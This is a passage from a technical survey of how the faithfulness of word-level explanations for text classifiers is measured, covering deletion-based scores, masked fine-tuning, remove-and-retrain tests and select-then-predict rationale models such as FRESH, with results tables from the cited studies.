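| Features 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The pair of features 2 and 3 ranks first on sufficiency, and the pair of features 3 and 4 ranks first on comprehensiveness. Features 1 and 2 cause the largest drops when deleted one at a time, but as a pair they rank last on both measures.

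Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because a rationale can be interpreted in two ways, not because of errors in measuring a single quantity. It can mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that these words are enough to support it. A list of words alone doesn't indicate which is meant, so the interpretation has to depend on how the explanation will be used. This is convincing for the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but it doesn't justify a measure that rewards a method for keeping more text.

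For example, when US lenders refuse credit, they must send the applicant a letter that states all the principal reasons. Suppose an applicant has large debts and a short credit history, and either would have been enough for refusal. A letter that mentions only the debts would have perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness, because the applicant could pay off the debts, apply again and still be refused.

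## How deleting words distorts the measurement

Every score in the previous section compares a model's output on a complete text with its output on the same text with words deleted. The scores are based on the assumption that a changed prediction means the deleted words mattered, which holds only if the model handles incomplete text sensibly. Ordinary training includes no such text, so it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, and the model may behave erratically on it. The prediction may therefore have changed because words were missing, whichever words they were.

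In an invented example, a classifier gives "The movie is great. I really liked it" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Masking "great", which means replacing it with a blank symbol, lowers the probability by 0.35, to 0.60. If masking "movie" lowers it to 0.65, most of the drop for "great" is probably this model's reaction to a blank. Comparing that drop with the drops from masking randomly chosen words removes some of the error, but only to the extent that a blank affects the model equally in every position.

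Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be in images. They trained a standard classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it labelled 76.68% of the test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels must have held enough information for most of the right answers, so the first classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

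Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that such inputs are a problem but want a stronger argument. They point out that for a single trained model, replacing the words is unambiguously what changed the output. A model trained on inputs with blanks would be a different model. They argue instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data about which words count as evidence, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on the random starting weights and on settings that the developer chose for other reasons.

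Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a blank, so every explanation depends on the model's output for a blank, which never occurred in training. Suppose one training run happens to produce a model that gives a blank a 0.50 probability of being positive, and another produces a model that gives it 0.90. If both models give "superb" 0.95, its comprehensiveness is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about "superb". Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. The score accurately reflects how the model treats blanks, which few people want to know.

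### What to put in the gap

A researcher can remove a word by deleting it and closing the gap, replacing it with the mask symbol or a vector of zeros, or making the attention layers ignore its position. The researcher can also fill the gap with plausible words from a language model and average the predictions. Hase and colleagues compared all five methods on BERT and RoBERTa models for natural language inference and film-review sentiment. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens and took the remaining accuracy as a sign of how closely the damaged text resembled the model's training data.

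The mask symbol and the attention method did best. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask symbol for BERT on film reviews, and closing up the text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points. Plausible words often scored more than 10 points below the best method, which is surprising because the filled-in texts should look the most natural. One possible reason is that a plausible word can carry the opposite sentiment, in which case accuracy is a poor measure of familiarity for that method. Better fillers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

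### Retraining after deletion

The remedy that Hooker and colleagues proposed, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), gives models practice on damaged inputs before testing them:

1. Train a model, and use the attribution method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in every image with the average colour.
3. Train new models from scratch on the damaged training images, five times to average out chance, and record their accuracy on the damaged test images.
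4. Repeat with 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random pixels.

Removing the inputs that a good ranking places highest should make accuracy fall faster than removing inputs at random. On three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients (which average the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) and a third popular method did no better than random removal, and usually worse. All three had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image did far better than random removal. Their success may partly reflect the test, because *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test has a persistent bias towards blurry heat maps.

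Redundancy is a problem here too. If a method correctly ranks "great" first in the film review, a model retrained with that word masked can still get the label from "liked". Accuracy then stays high, just as it would if the ranking were bad. To address this, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain the model, rank the remaining tokens again, and repeat until none are left. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" near the top, so it is masked next. On patients' records labelled for diabetes, which are repetitive, ranking by gradients beat random masking only in this recursive version.

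They summarised each curve in one number. A score of 100 means that performance drops at once to its level on fully masked text, 0 means that the method does no better than random masking, and a negative score means that it does worse. Some of their results were:

| Dataset | Attention, BiLSTM | Gradients, BiLSTM | Integrated gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
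|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SST (film reviews) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 (questions on artificial stories) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients were worse than random on SNLI with one network and the best method with the other. They were also worse than random on bAbI-3 with RoBERTa, though the uncertainty is large. They take about fifty times as much computation as plain gradients, and Madsen and colleagues think the extra computation is rarely worth it.

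Retraining also introduces an error. The rankings explain the correct label, so the pattern of blanks can reveal it. Suppose a method ranks "bad" highly in negative reviews but not in positive ones, which might contain "not bad". After masking, "bad" remains only in positive reviews, and a retrained model can learn to treat it as a sign of praise. In the bAbI-3 experiment with RoBERTa, performance rose slightly at 60% masking, even though the text contained less information. This leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

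A more serious problem is that the retrained model is a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if removing some inputs hurts a retrained model, those inputs were very likely informative to the original. However, the original may also have relied on inputs that a retrained model can do without, and I think their own demonstration is an example of this.

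The demonstration used artificial data with sixteen features, only four of which carried information about the label. When Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve uninformative features first, a linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until all twelve were gone. They count this as a success for retraining. But removing a feature can change a linear model's output only if the feature has a non-zero weight, so the original model must have been using those twelve, probably to cancel out noise that all sixteen features shared. The test without retraining correctly measured that model's reliance on them, whereas retraining measured which features a model of this kind needs to predict the label.

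Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their recursive test evaluates an architecture and shows only what to expect of a particular model on average. It also needs rankings for a whole dataset, so it can't check a single rationale. Neither version of the test is much help to an applicant who disputes the stated reason for a refused loan.

### Training the task model on masked text

The alternative is to train the task model on texts with blanks before explaining its predictions. Hase and colleagues do this by doubling each training batch. Every text appears once in full and once with a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens kept, and both copies have the same label. Removing the words that an explanation method picks out would be closer to the eventual test, but some methods run the model hundreds or thousands of times per text, which is too slow during training.

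This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets but raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between fillers.

The training also changed the faithfulness scores. The table gives these scores, in percentage points, for the simplest search method, which tries many random selections of words and keeps the one that scores best.

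| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary model (lower is better) | Sufficiency, mask-trained model | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, mask-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.1 | −12.7 | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | −1.5 | −1.2 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | −7.4 | −6.0 | 35.3 | 22.2 |

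Comprehensiveness got worse on every dataset when models were trained on fragments. Hase and colleagues argue that a strange enough fragment can easily push an ordinary model to extreme confidence, so a search can find selections that score well by exploiting this. They warn against preferring ordinary models because they seem easier to explain. Their explanation for the drop is plausible, but it may not account for all of it. A model trained on fragments has also learned to use whatever words remain, so it may really depend less on any particular few. The scores can't show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

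The distortion matters most for methods that optimise the scores directly. Hase and colleagues' method, Parallel Local Search, starts from ten random selections, repeatedly tries a small change to each, and keeps the change only if the score improves. When every method they compared was limited to about a thousand runs of the model per explanation, it was the only one that consistently beat random search. It beat LIME by up to 20.8 points of comprehensiveness. They recommend using it on mask-trained models, where a high score is less likely to come from an odd reaction to blanks.

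### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the idea to every level of masking. RoBERTa is a natural starting point because its pretraining consists of guessing masked words. But that pretraining masks only a small share of the tokens, deletion tests mask anything up to all of them, and ordinary fine-tuning can make the model forget the mask symbol altogether. Their procedure, masked fine-tuning, changes how each training batch is built:

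1. Leave half of the texts in the batch as they are.
2. For each of the other texts, draw a masking rate at random, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely.
3. Mask each token of that text with that probability, and keep the original label.
4. Train on the whole batch as usual.

They also keep a masked and an unmasked copy of the validation data, and use both to choose which training checkpoint to keep. A masked text keeps its original label even when the decisive word is gone. Training on many such texts teaches the model how likely each label is given only the remaining words. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on this probability.

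Training on batches of half masked and half unmasked text didn't reduce average performance on unmasked text across 16 classification datasets, and on some datasets performance rose. The datasets covered inference, paraphrase, sentiment, medical diagnosis, grammatical acceptability and question answering. The average excludes runs of the larger RoBERTa that failed to converge on two of the artificial question-answering datasets (three out of five in the worst case). Training also took roughly twice as many passes through the data. Training on masked texts alone did reduce performance, so the unmasked half of the batch is necessary.

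A simple check is to run the model on completely masked text. The input then contains no information except the text's length, so the model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, while masked fine-tuning brought them up to about that level. Carton and colleagues' correction for blank text relies on the model's output for a blank input, so this result also casts doubt on the correction when the task model has had only ordinary training.

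Nobody knows how well a model should perform on partly masked text, so Madsen and colleagues used MaSF, a statistical test that other researchers had developed for image models. They first ran the model on randomly masked validation texts and recorded the largest value of each internal feature across each text, to find the normal range. For a new masked text, the test works out how unusual each value is and combines the results across features and layers into a single p-value. It then combines the p-values of all the test texts. A result below 0.05 counts as evidence that the masked texts are unlike the inputs the model normally handles.

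They ran the test separately for each attribution method, because masking the most important words isn't the same as masking words at random. Only masked fine-tuning passed consistently, though it failed on a few datasets at 100% masking. The ordinary model also passed on BoolQ, perhaps because the training set was too small to make it forget the mask symbol. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since this kind of test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that inputs are familiar.

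### Nine attribution methods on a mask-trained model

The recursive test no longer needs retraining if the model can handle masked tokens. Madsen and colleagues rank the tokens, mask the top 10%, rank the rest again, and repeat, using the same model throughout. They compared nine methods, six that use gradients and three that mask words. Leave-one-out masks each token in turn and records the change in output. Beam search builds a masking order one token at a time, keeping the ten most promising orders at each step.

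Some methods have a signed version, which separates words that support the label from words that count against it, and an absolute version, which ranks words only by the size of their effect. Each score below is the area between the method's curve and the curve for random masking, in percentage points, for the smaller RoBERTa.

| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | bAbI-2 (questions on artificial stories) |
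|---|---|---|
| Gradient, two ways of measuring its size | 12.2 and 12.1 | 28.5 and 28.5 |
| Input times gradient, absolute | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Input times gradient, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search, signed | 56.4 | 41.1 |

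Madsen and colleagues conclude that masking-based methods are consistently the most faithful. Their lead is large on film reviews, but on bAbI-2 signed integrated gradients do as well as signed leave-one-out, and beam search is less than a point ahead. Comparing signed methods with each other is fairer, because a signed method can remove only the words that support a prediction and push the model towards the opposite label.

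The masking-based methods have a built-in advantage here, as LIME does on ERASER, and beam search even optimises something very close to the test itself. Masked fine-tuning gives a reason to trust that optimisation, at least for models trained this way. It is harder to say whether masked fine-tuning also makes explanations more faithful. Gradient methods scored higher here than in the recursive test with retraining (40.4 against 26.1 for gradients on film reviews, after rescaling), but the models differ and the older test leaks the label. These models can't be compared directly with an ordinary model, because the test is invalid on a model that can't handle blanks.

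Beam search also takes a lot of computation. The number of runs grows with the square of the text's length, and Madsen and colleagues couldn't use it on the four datasets with long texts.

### Models that are already finished

Masked fine-tuning trains no extractor and worked with nearly the same settings on all 16 datasets, so it is more general across tasks than most methods. It isn't general across models, though, because each task model needs the special fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues say that faithfulness can't be an afterthought with their method. Someone who receives a finished classifier can't add the fine-tuning without changing the classifier, and fine-tuning a copy and explaining the copy would bring back the problem with retraining.

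Madsen and colleagues also tested only masked language models. Generative models such as Llama predict the next word and normally have no mask symbol. Vafa and colleagues had used a similar fine-tuning step for generative models in 2021. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding a mask symbol in further pretraining, or telling a model in the prompt that a certain marker stands for redacted text, but they leave support for generative models to future work.

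One proposed solution for finished generative models is to use the soft measures from the previous section, which remove words partially or at random according to their scores. I doubt that this solves the problem. In the version that Huang and Chan apply to Llama and Mistral, a removed word becomes a vector of zeros, so the model still receives a text with gaps, and zeros were a poor filler for BERT. One of their two test settings partly helps by keeping the attention weights from the original text, so a blank can't redirect the model's attention and a change in output mostly reflects the lost content. However, the later layers may still receive unfamiliar vectors. *ICE* (2026) compares attributions for several language models under two ways of removing words, and reports that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, language, dataset and removal method.

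*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to bring the idea to generative models, starting at pretraining. Its text generator, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, is a diffusion language model. It learns by restoring masked tokens in texts with anything from none to all of their tokens masked, so masked tokens are part of its normal input. To explain an output token, one masks an input token and measures the change in the output token's raw score.

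The paper defines an explanation as faithful only if it predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model in a way that training prepared the model for. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That figure reflects the whole design, including a layer of human-readable concepts, so it doesn't measure how much masking alone lowers performance.

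Pretraining on blanks meets the second condition for masked words, but the first can still fail. For example, when several words are redundant, masking any one of them changes nothing, so each scores zero. Masking them all does change the model's prediction, even though their scores add up to zero.

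## Models that select words first and predict from them alone

Masked fine-tuning prepares a model for texts with gaps. A select-then-predict model goes further by predicting only from such texts. Its extractor network reads the whole text and marks the words of the rationale, and its predictor network receives only those words and gives the label. Fragments are the predictor's normal input, so most of the distortions in the previous section don't arise. The design also seems to offer an exact record of the information available to the predictor, which no test of an ordinary classifier can offer.

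### Learning to select without marked examples

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, developed the design on beer reviews. Each review comes with star ratings for aspects such as appearance, smell and palate, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their model handles a review in three steps:

1. The extractor, a recurrent network, reads the review and gives every word a probability of selection.
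2. It draws a mask from those probabilities, a string of ones and zeros in which 1 keeps a word and 0 hides it.
3. The predictor reads the words marked 1 and predicts the rating.

Nobody tells the extractor which words to choose. Both networks learn from the ratings alone, by lowering this cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches)

A switch is a place where the mask changes from 0 to 1 or back. The λ₁ term penalises long rationales, and the λ₂ term penalises fragmented ones. Lei and colleagues set λ₁ to around 0.0003 and λ₂ to twice that. In a ten-word text, the mask 0011100000 selects three words with two switches, for a penalty of 0.0021. The mask 0101010000 also selects three words but has six switches, for a penalty of 0.0045. Their best network had a mean squared error of about 0.009 on full reviews, so the 0.0024 difference between those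 penalties is large enough to matter.

What training should minimise is the average cost over every mask the extractor might draw. The average review has 145 words and therefore more than 10⁴³ possible masks, far too many to add up. Nor can the usual training method, which follows the slope of the cost, pass through the mask. A tiny change in a word's probability either leaves the sampled 0 or 1 as it was or flips it, so there is no slope to follow. Lei and colleagues instead draw a few masks and estimate the slope from them, a technique called REINFORCE:

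slope for the extractor ≈ average over sampled masks of cost(mask) × ∇ log p(mask | text)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction that adjusts the extractor's weights to make that mask more likely. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, and moves them further when the mask has a high loss, so the extractor gradually comes to select masks with lower loss more often.

This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. It relies on a few masks sampled from an enormous number of possible ones, and each mask yields a single loss for the whole selection. If a mask keeps one decisive phrase and eleven useless words, the loss doesn't show which of them helped. The predictor is also still learning, so the same mask can have a different loss later in training. A poor early selection can reinforce itself, because the predictor gets better at using whatever words it receives.

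In the original experiments, the method did well on a measure that captures only plausibility: the share of selected words that fell in a sentence about the right aspect. Lei and colleagues calculated it on about a thousand reviews with labels showing which aspect each sentence discusses. For appearance, the share was 96.3%, compared with 80.6% for the words with the highest weights in an attention model. The corresponding figures were 95.1% and 88.4% for smell, and 80.2% and 65.3% for palate.

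### Making training more stable

Later researchers had more trouble. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) found REINFORCE unstable and replaced it. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained a version of Lei and colleagues' model on film-review sentences five times, changing only the random seed, and its F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

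One remedy is a mask with a usable slope. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, let each mask value lie anywhere from 0 to 1, but arranged for it to land on exactly 0 or exactly 1 much of the time. For each word, the model draws a random number u between 0 and 1. It transforms u with a smooth formula whose two settings, a and b, come from the extractor, stretches the result so that it runs from slightly below 0 to slightly above 1, and cuts off whatever lies outside:

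k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

mask value = t, raised to 0 if negative and lowered to 1 if above 1

With a and b both at 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t = −0.06 and a mask value of 0. A draw of 0.5 gives t = 0.58, which is also the mask value, and a draw of 0.9 gives t = 1.08 and a mask value of 1. Because all the randomness is in u, the mask for a fixed u changes smoothly with a and b except at the two cut-offs, so the model can be trained by gradient descent. The probability that a word gets a zero also has an exact formula. Bastings and colleagues use it to calculate the expected length of a rationale, and they adjust the penalty during training until that length reaches a chosen target. On the beer reviews, 98.1% of the selected words were in the right sentences for appearance and 89.8% for palate, compared with 94.8% and 80.5% for their own reimplementation of the older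 model.

Paranjape and colleagues used a different smooth approximation and selected whole sentences. Their model was still less accurate than one that read everything, scoring 84.7 against 89.5 on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, for example. But reading less can't be the main reason for such losses, because they also trained networks that read only human rationales, and these beat networks that read the full text by 76.6 to 66.8 on MultiRC and 85.9 to 65.6 on BoolQ. A perfect extractor would apparently improve accuracy, though these scores may slightly overstate the gain. The annotators knew the answer when they marked the reasons for it, so their choice of sentences may have hinted at it.

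### FRESH

Jain and colleagues' remedy was to stop training the two networks together. The paper's four authors, Jain, Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter, had been on opposite sides of the dispute over attention, and their method makes the dispute largely irrelevant to the result. They call it FRESH, for Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding. It has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts, and use an attribution method to score every word.
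2. Turn the scores into a rationale, either with a fixed rule or by training an extractor to imitate the rule's choices. One rule keeps the highest-scoring words wherever they are, and the other keeps the unbroken span with the highest total score.
3. Train a new predictor, from the beginning, on the rationales alone.

The word scores don't have to be faithful to the first-stage classifier, because they are used only to select words, and the rationale is meant to explain the new predictor. No stage needs sampling, and the method avoids the long search for good penalty settings that Lei and colleagues' model required.

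The table gives average F1 scores for the best variant of each method. All the networks are BERT or close relatives of it.

| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
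| Movie reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | – |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

FRESH comes close to the full-text score on long documents and loses most on SST, where sentences average 17 words and 20% of a sentence is three or four words. The comparison with the older methods somewhat favours FRESH, which had four variants to pick from while they had two. The older models also tended to select either everything or nothing, so Jain and colleagues forced those models' rationales to the set length at test time. However, FRESH was much steadier, and its five runs on SST with attention scores all fell between 0.80 and 0.82.

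In a user study, people replaced the predictor and guessed the label from the rationale. They were right on 92% of the movie reviews and 69% of the MultiRC questions when they read FRESH's unbroken spans. They scored 84% and 65% with random spans of the same length, so the selection helped human readers only a little. With human rationales, they scored 99% and 87%. Participants found unbroken spans easier to read than scattered words, especially on MultiRC, where they rated the spans 3.68 out of 5 and the scattered words 2.50.

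### The argument from construction

Jain and colleagues call FRESH faithful by construction, and others make the same claim for the whole family of models. The argument has three steps:

1. The predictor received only the selected words.
2. So nothing else in the text influenced the prediction.
3. So the selected words are a faithful rationale for the prediction.

The premise that the predictor uses only the selected words depends on how the model is built, and it can fail. In a recurrent network or a transformer, the vector at one position carries information from the others, so a predictor that receives selected vectors instead of selected words may receive much of the hidden text too. Paranjape and colleagues guard against this by applying the mask in every layer of the predictor. FRESH avoids the problem more simply by building a new dataset that contains only the snippets. Bastings and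 colleagues' masks raise a subtler problem, because a word can enter at 0.3 or 0.8 of its normal strength, and the extractor sets that strength after reading the whole text. An ordinary highlight marks a word only as in or out, so it doesn't show the strength.

Even when the predictor sees only the selected words, other words can influence the prediction, because the extractor reads the whole text and a hidden word can change which words it selects. Jacovi and Goldberg devised their review of the film about Iran for this kind of model. Suppose an extractor has learned to imitate human rationales, which rarely include a country's name. It selects "disappointed" when the review mentions Iran and "interesting" when the review mentions Hawaii. The predictor labels the first selection negative and the second positive, so replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" reverses the label even though the predictor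 never saw either word. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) repeat a common description of these models as certifying that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. That is true of the predictor but not of the whole model, which is what a user deals with.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example of this in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. Any black-box classifier first labels the full text. A selector then picks the first word of the text if the label is positive and the first two if it is negative. A predictor trained on these selections can match the black box exactly by counting words. The rationale is short and the predictor sees nothing else, but the selected words don't explain why the text received its label.

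Zheng and colleagues also describe a version that is harder to notice. The hidden classifier labels the text, and the extractor then picks the three most positive or three most negative words, according to the label. A single network can learn to imitate both steps, leaving no separate classifier for an inspector to find. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the problem for users with a long, mixed review of a book holder. One imaginary model highlights only "nice" and predicts a positive label. A user who suspects that the holder's sturdiness made no difference to the decision can't confirm this from the highlight, because the sturdiness may have affected the extractor's choice of "nice".

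### Evidence that labels leak through the selection

These invented models show that a code is possible but don't prove that trained networks use one. To look for signs of one, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess the model's prediction from the mask alone, without the words. It guessed the following percentages of predictions correctly.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
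|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

The positions of the selected words often carry information about the label. This can happen even when the extractor works as intended. For example, if disappointed reviewers tend to save their verdict for the end, the extractor will select later words in negative reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the predictors may not use this information.

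Their other test has a better control. They guessed the prediction from the rationale's length and its counts of capital letters and punctuation marks, then did the same with the full text. The results on IMDb were 51.2% for the full text, 57.8% for Lei and colleagues' rationales and 52.5% for FRESH's. So selecting a rationale made these features more informative about the prediction, though only slightly with FRESH.

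*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence of the problem, which it calls degeneration. Its example comes from a version of the beer task that involved only appearance, where Lei and colleagues' model often selected colour words. From a review that praised a dark beer with "a huge tan head" and "thick lacing", the model selected only the colour. Most of these reviews open with the colour, so the two networks could have used some colours to stand for good ratings and others for bad ones. The model was also less accurate than one that read the full text (76.4% against 82.3%).

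Yu and colleagues then built an extractor that receives a predicted label before it selects words, so it can easily pass the label on through its selection. They trained another network on the leftover words to see how much evidence the extractor had missed. The table shows accuracy on the beer reviews and on a 19-class task in which the model names the relation between two things in a sentence.

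| Model | Beer, from selected words | Beer, from the rest | Relations, from selected words | Relations, from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| The same, with an adversary | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Extractor given a predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| The same, with an adversary | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

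On the beer reviews, the extractor that was given a predicted label left more evidence in the unselected text than random selection did. Yet the predictor was right 87.0% of the time using only the selected words, nearly matching a network that read the full reviews (87.1%). Redundant evidence can hardly explain both results, since random selections from the same reviews gave an accuracy of only 74.3%. The extractor must have encoded the label in its choice of words. Extractors are not usually given a predicted label, but an ordinary one with enough capacity can work out the label itself.

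### Why those words, and whose prediction

Suppose that a particular model uses no code. The last step, from what influenced the prediction to a faithful rationale, still claims too much.

The guarantee doesn't show why the extractor chose these words or how the predictor used them, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. Zheng and colleagues compare the rationale with the vector that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. The final layer receives only that vector, so by the argument from construction the vector should be a faithful explanation of the label. Nobody accepts it as one, because nobody understands how the earlier layers produced it. The comparison is imperfect because people can read a rationale, but readability has more to do with plausibility than with faithfulness.

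Zheng and colleagues also tested whether people can understand the selection. They replaced single words in SST sentences with close synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept only the cases in which the prediction stayed the same. The rationale changed in about 23% of cases for Lei and colleagues' model and 34% for Bastings and colleagues'. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, and guessing would give about 40. The test relies on the prediction assumption, and its results count more against Bastings and colleagues' model, where over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more places away. In Lei and colleagues' model, 78% of the changes affected the replaced word itself, which is easy to excuse.

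These models also do not guarantee that a rationale is comprehensive. They predict from the rationale alone, so it is sufficient by definition, but the words left out may also contain evidence for the prediction. In the beer experiment, a network that read only the words Lei and colleagues' extractor had rejected still got 74.6% right.

Finally, the guarantee applies to a new model. A bank can use its existing classifier for the first stage of FRESH, but the resulting rationales explain the new predictor and may be unfaithful to the existing classifier, because FRESH doesn't require faithful scores. To benefit from the guarantee, the bank would have to let the new predictor make the decisions and accept its extra errors. Jacovi and Goldberg calculate that FRESH makes 90% more errors than a full-text model on SST and 50% more on AGNews.

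### Adversaries, separate training and a different order

Defenders of the design have tried to close these gaps through training. The adversary in Yu and colleagues' table is a third network, which reads the rejected words and tries to predict the label from them. The extractor has to keep the predictor's loss (its average error) at least a margin h below the adversary's. If it falls short, it pays a penalty:

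penalty = max(predictor's loss − adversary's loss + h, 0)

The extractor is now penalized for using a crude code. If it signals the label with the first word and leaves out all the opinions, the adversary can predict the label from those opinions. In the experiments on beer reviews, adding the adversary to the extractor with a predicted label lowered the accuracy of predictions from the unselected text from 85.8% to 73.6%. The adversary helped Lei and colleagues' model only slightly, and both models still left a good deal of evidence outside the rationale.

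Yu and colleagues prove that a selection minimises the extractor's loss if it is sufficient, comprehensive and compact. But such a selection can still contain a code. Zheng and colleagues point out that an extractor could select all the real evidence and add one or two opening words as a signal. The adversary would find no evidence in the remaining words and the rationale would look excellent, yet the predictor could use only the signal. The adversary can't detect this because it checks which words the extractor selected, not which of them the predictor used. No experiment shows that training produces this arrangement, so the counterexample refutes the guarantee without showing that the method usually fails.

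Separate training, as in FRESH, instead removes the incentive for the two parts to develop a code together, because words are selected by a fixed rule that isn't adjusted to improve the predictor's accuracy. The weaker signals in FRESH's masks and punctuation are consistent with this. A code that looks deliberate is therefore unlikely, but accidental ones remain possible. The word scores come from a classifier that processes the full text and may already have predicted a label, and the predictor can use any pattern those scores create.

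Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to reverse the order. In their predict-select-verify scheme, a model first predicts from the full text. A selector then looks for words that lead the same model to the same label, and a check confirms that they do. Because the prediction comes first, the selection can't have caused it, and accuracy doesn't suffer. They argue that people read a highlight either as a summary the model made before deciding or as evidence for a decision already made. A select-then-predict model can't guarantee that either reading is correct, whereas the reversed order at least guarantees that the words support the decision.

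This claim is weaker than the one it replaces. Many different selections may pass the check, and if a model labels blank text "harmless", an empty selection would pass too. Zheng and colleagues object that the model may behave erratically on the incomplete text used in the check. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly anticipated this objection by including randomly highlighted texts in the model's fine-tuning, much as Hase and colleagues did with masked texts.

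### Correlations that the selection creates

Codes need not involve anything as purposeful as an extractor that works out the label first. Liu and colleagues argue that selection can create a false clue even in a dataset that contains none. Suppose every review has both full stops and commas, so neither says anything about the rating. If an extractor happens to select full stops somewhat more often from positive reviews, then among the selected fragments a full stop becomes evidence of a positive label:

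P(positive | full stop) = P(positive), but P(positive | full stop, this extractor) > P(positive)

If the extractor's selections happen to signal the label, the predictor can learn that signal, and training then reinforces the extractor for supplying it. In one reported example, the whole rationale for a positive label on a beer review was a full stop.

Their main demonstration uses reviews labelled for aroma. They trained an extractor only to meet length and continuity targets, so it selected about 10% of each text without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these arbitrary fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to the accuracy of a network that read the full texts. To check whether the fragments contained enough opinion to predict the label, they gave the fragments to the full-text network, which reached only about 58%. They conclude that the new predictor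 had learned meaningless patterns.

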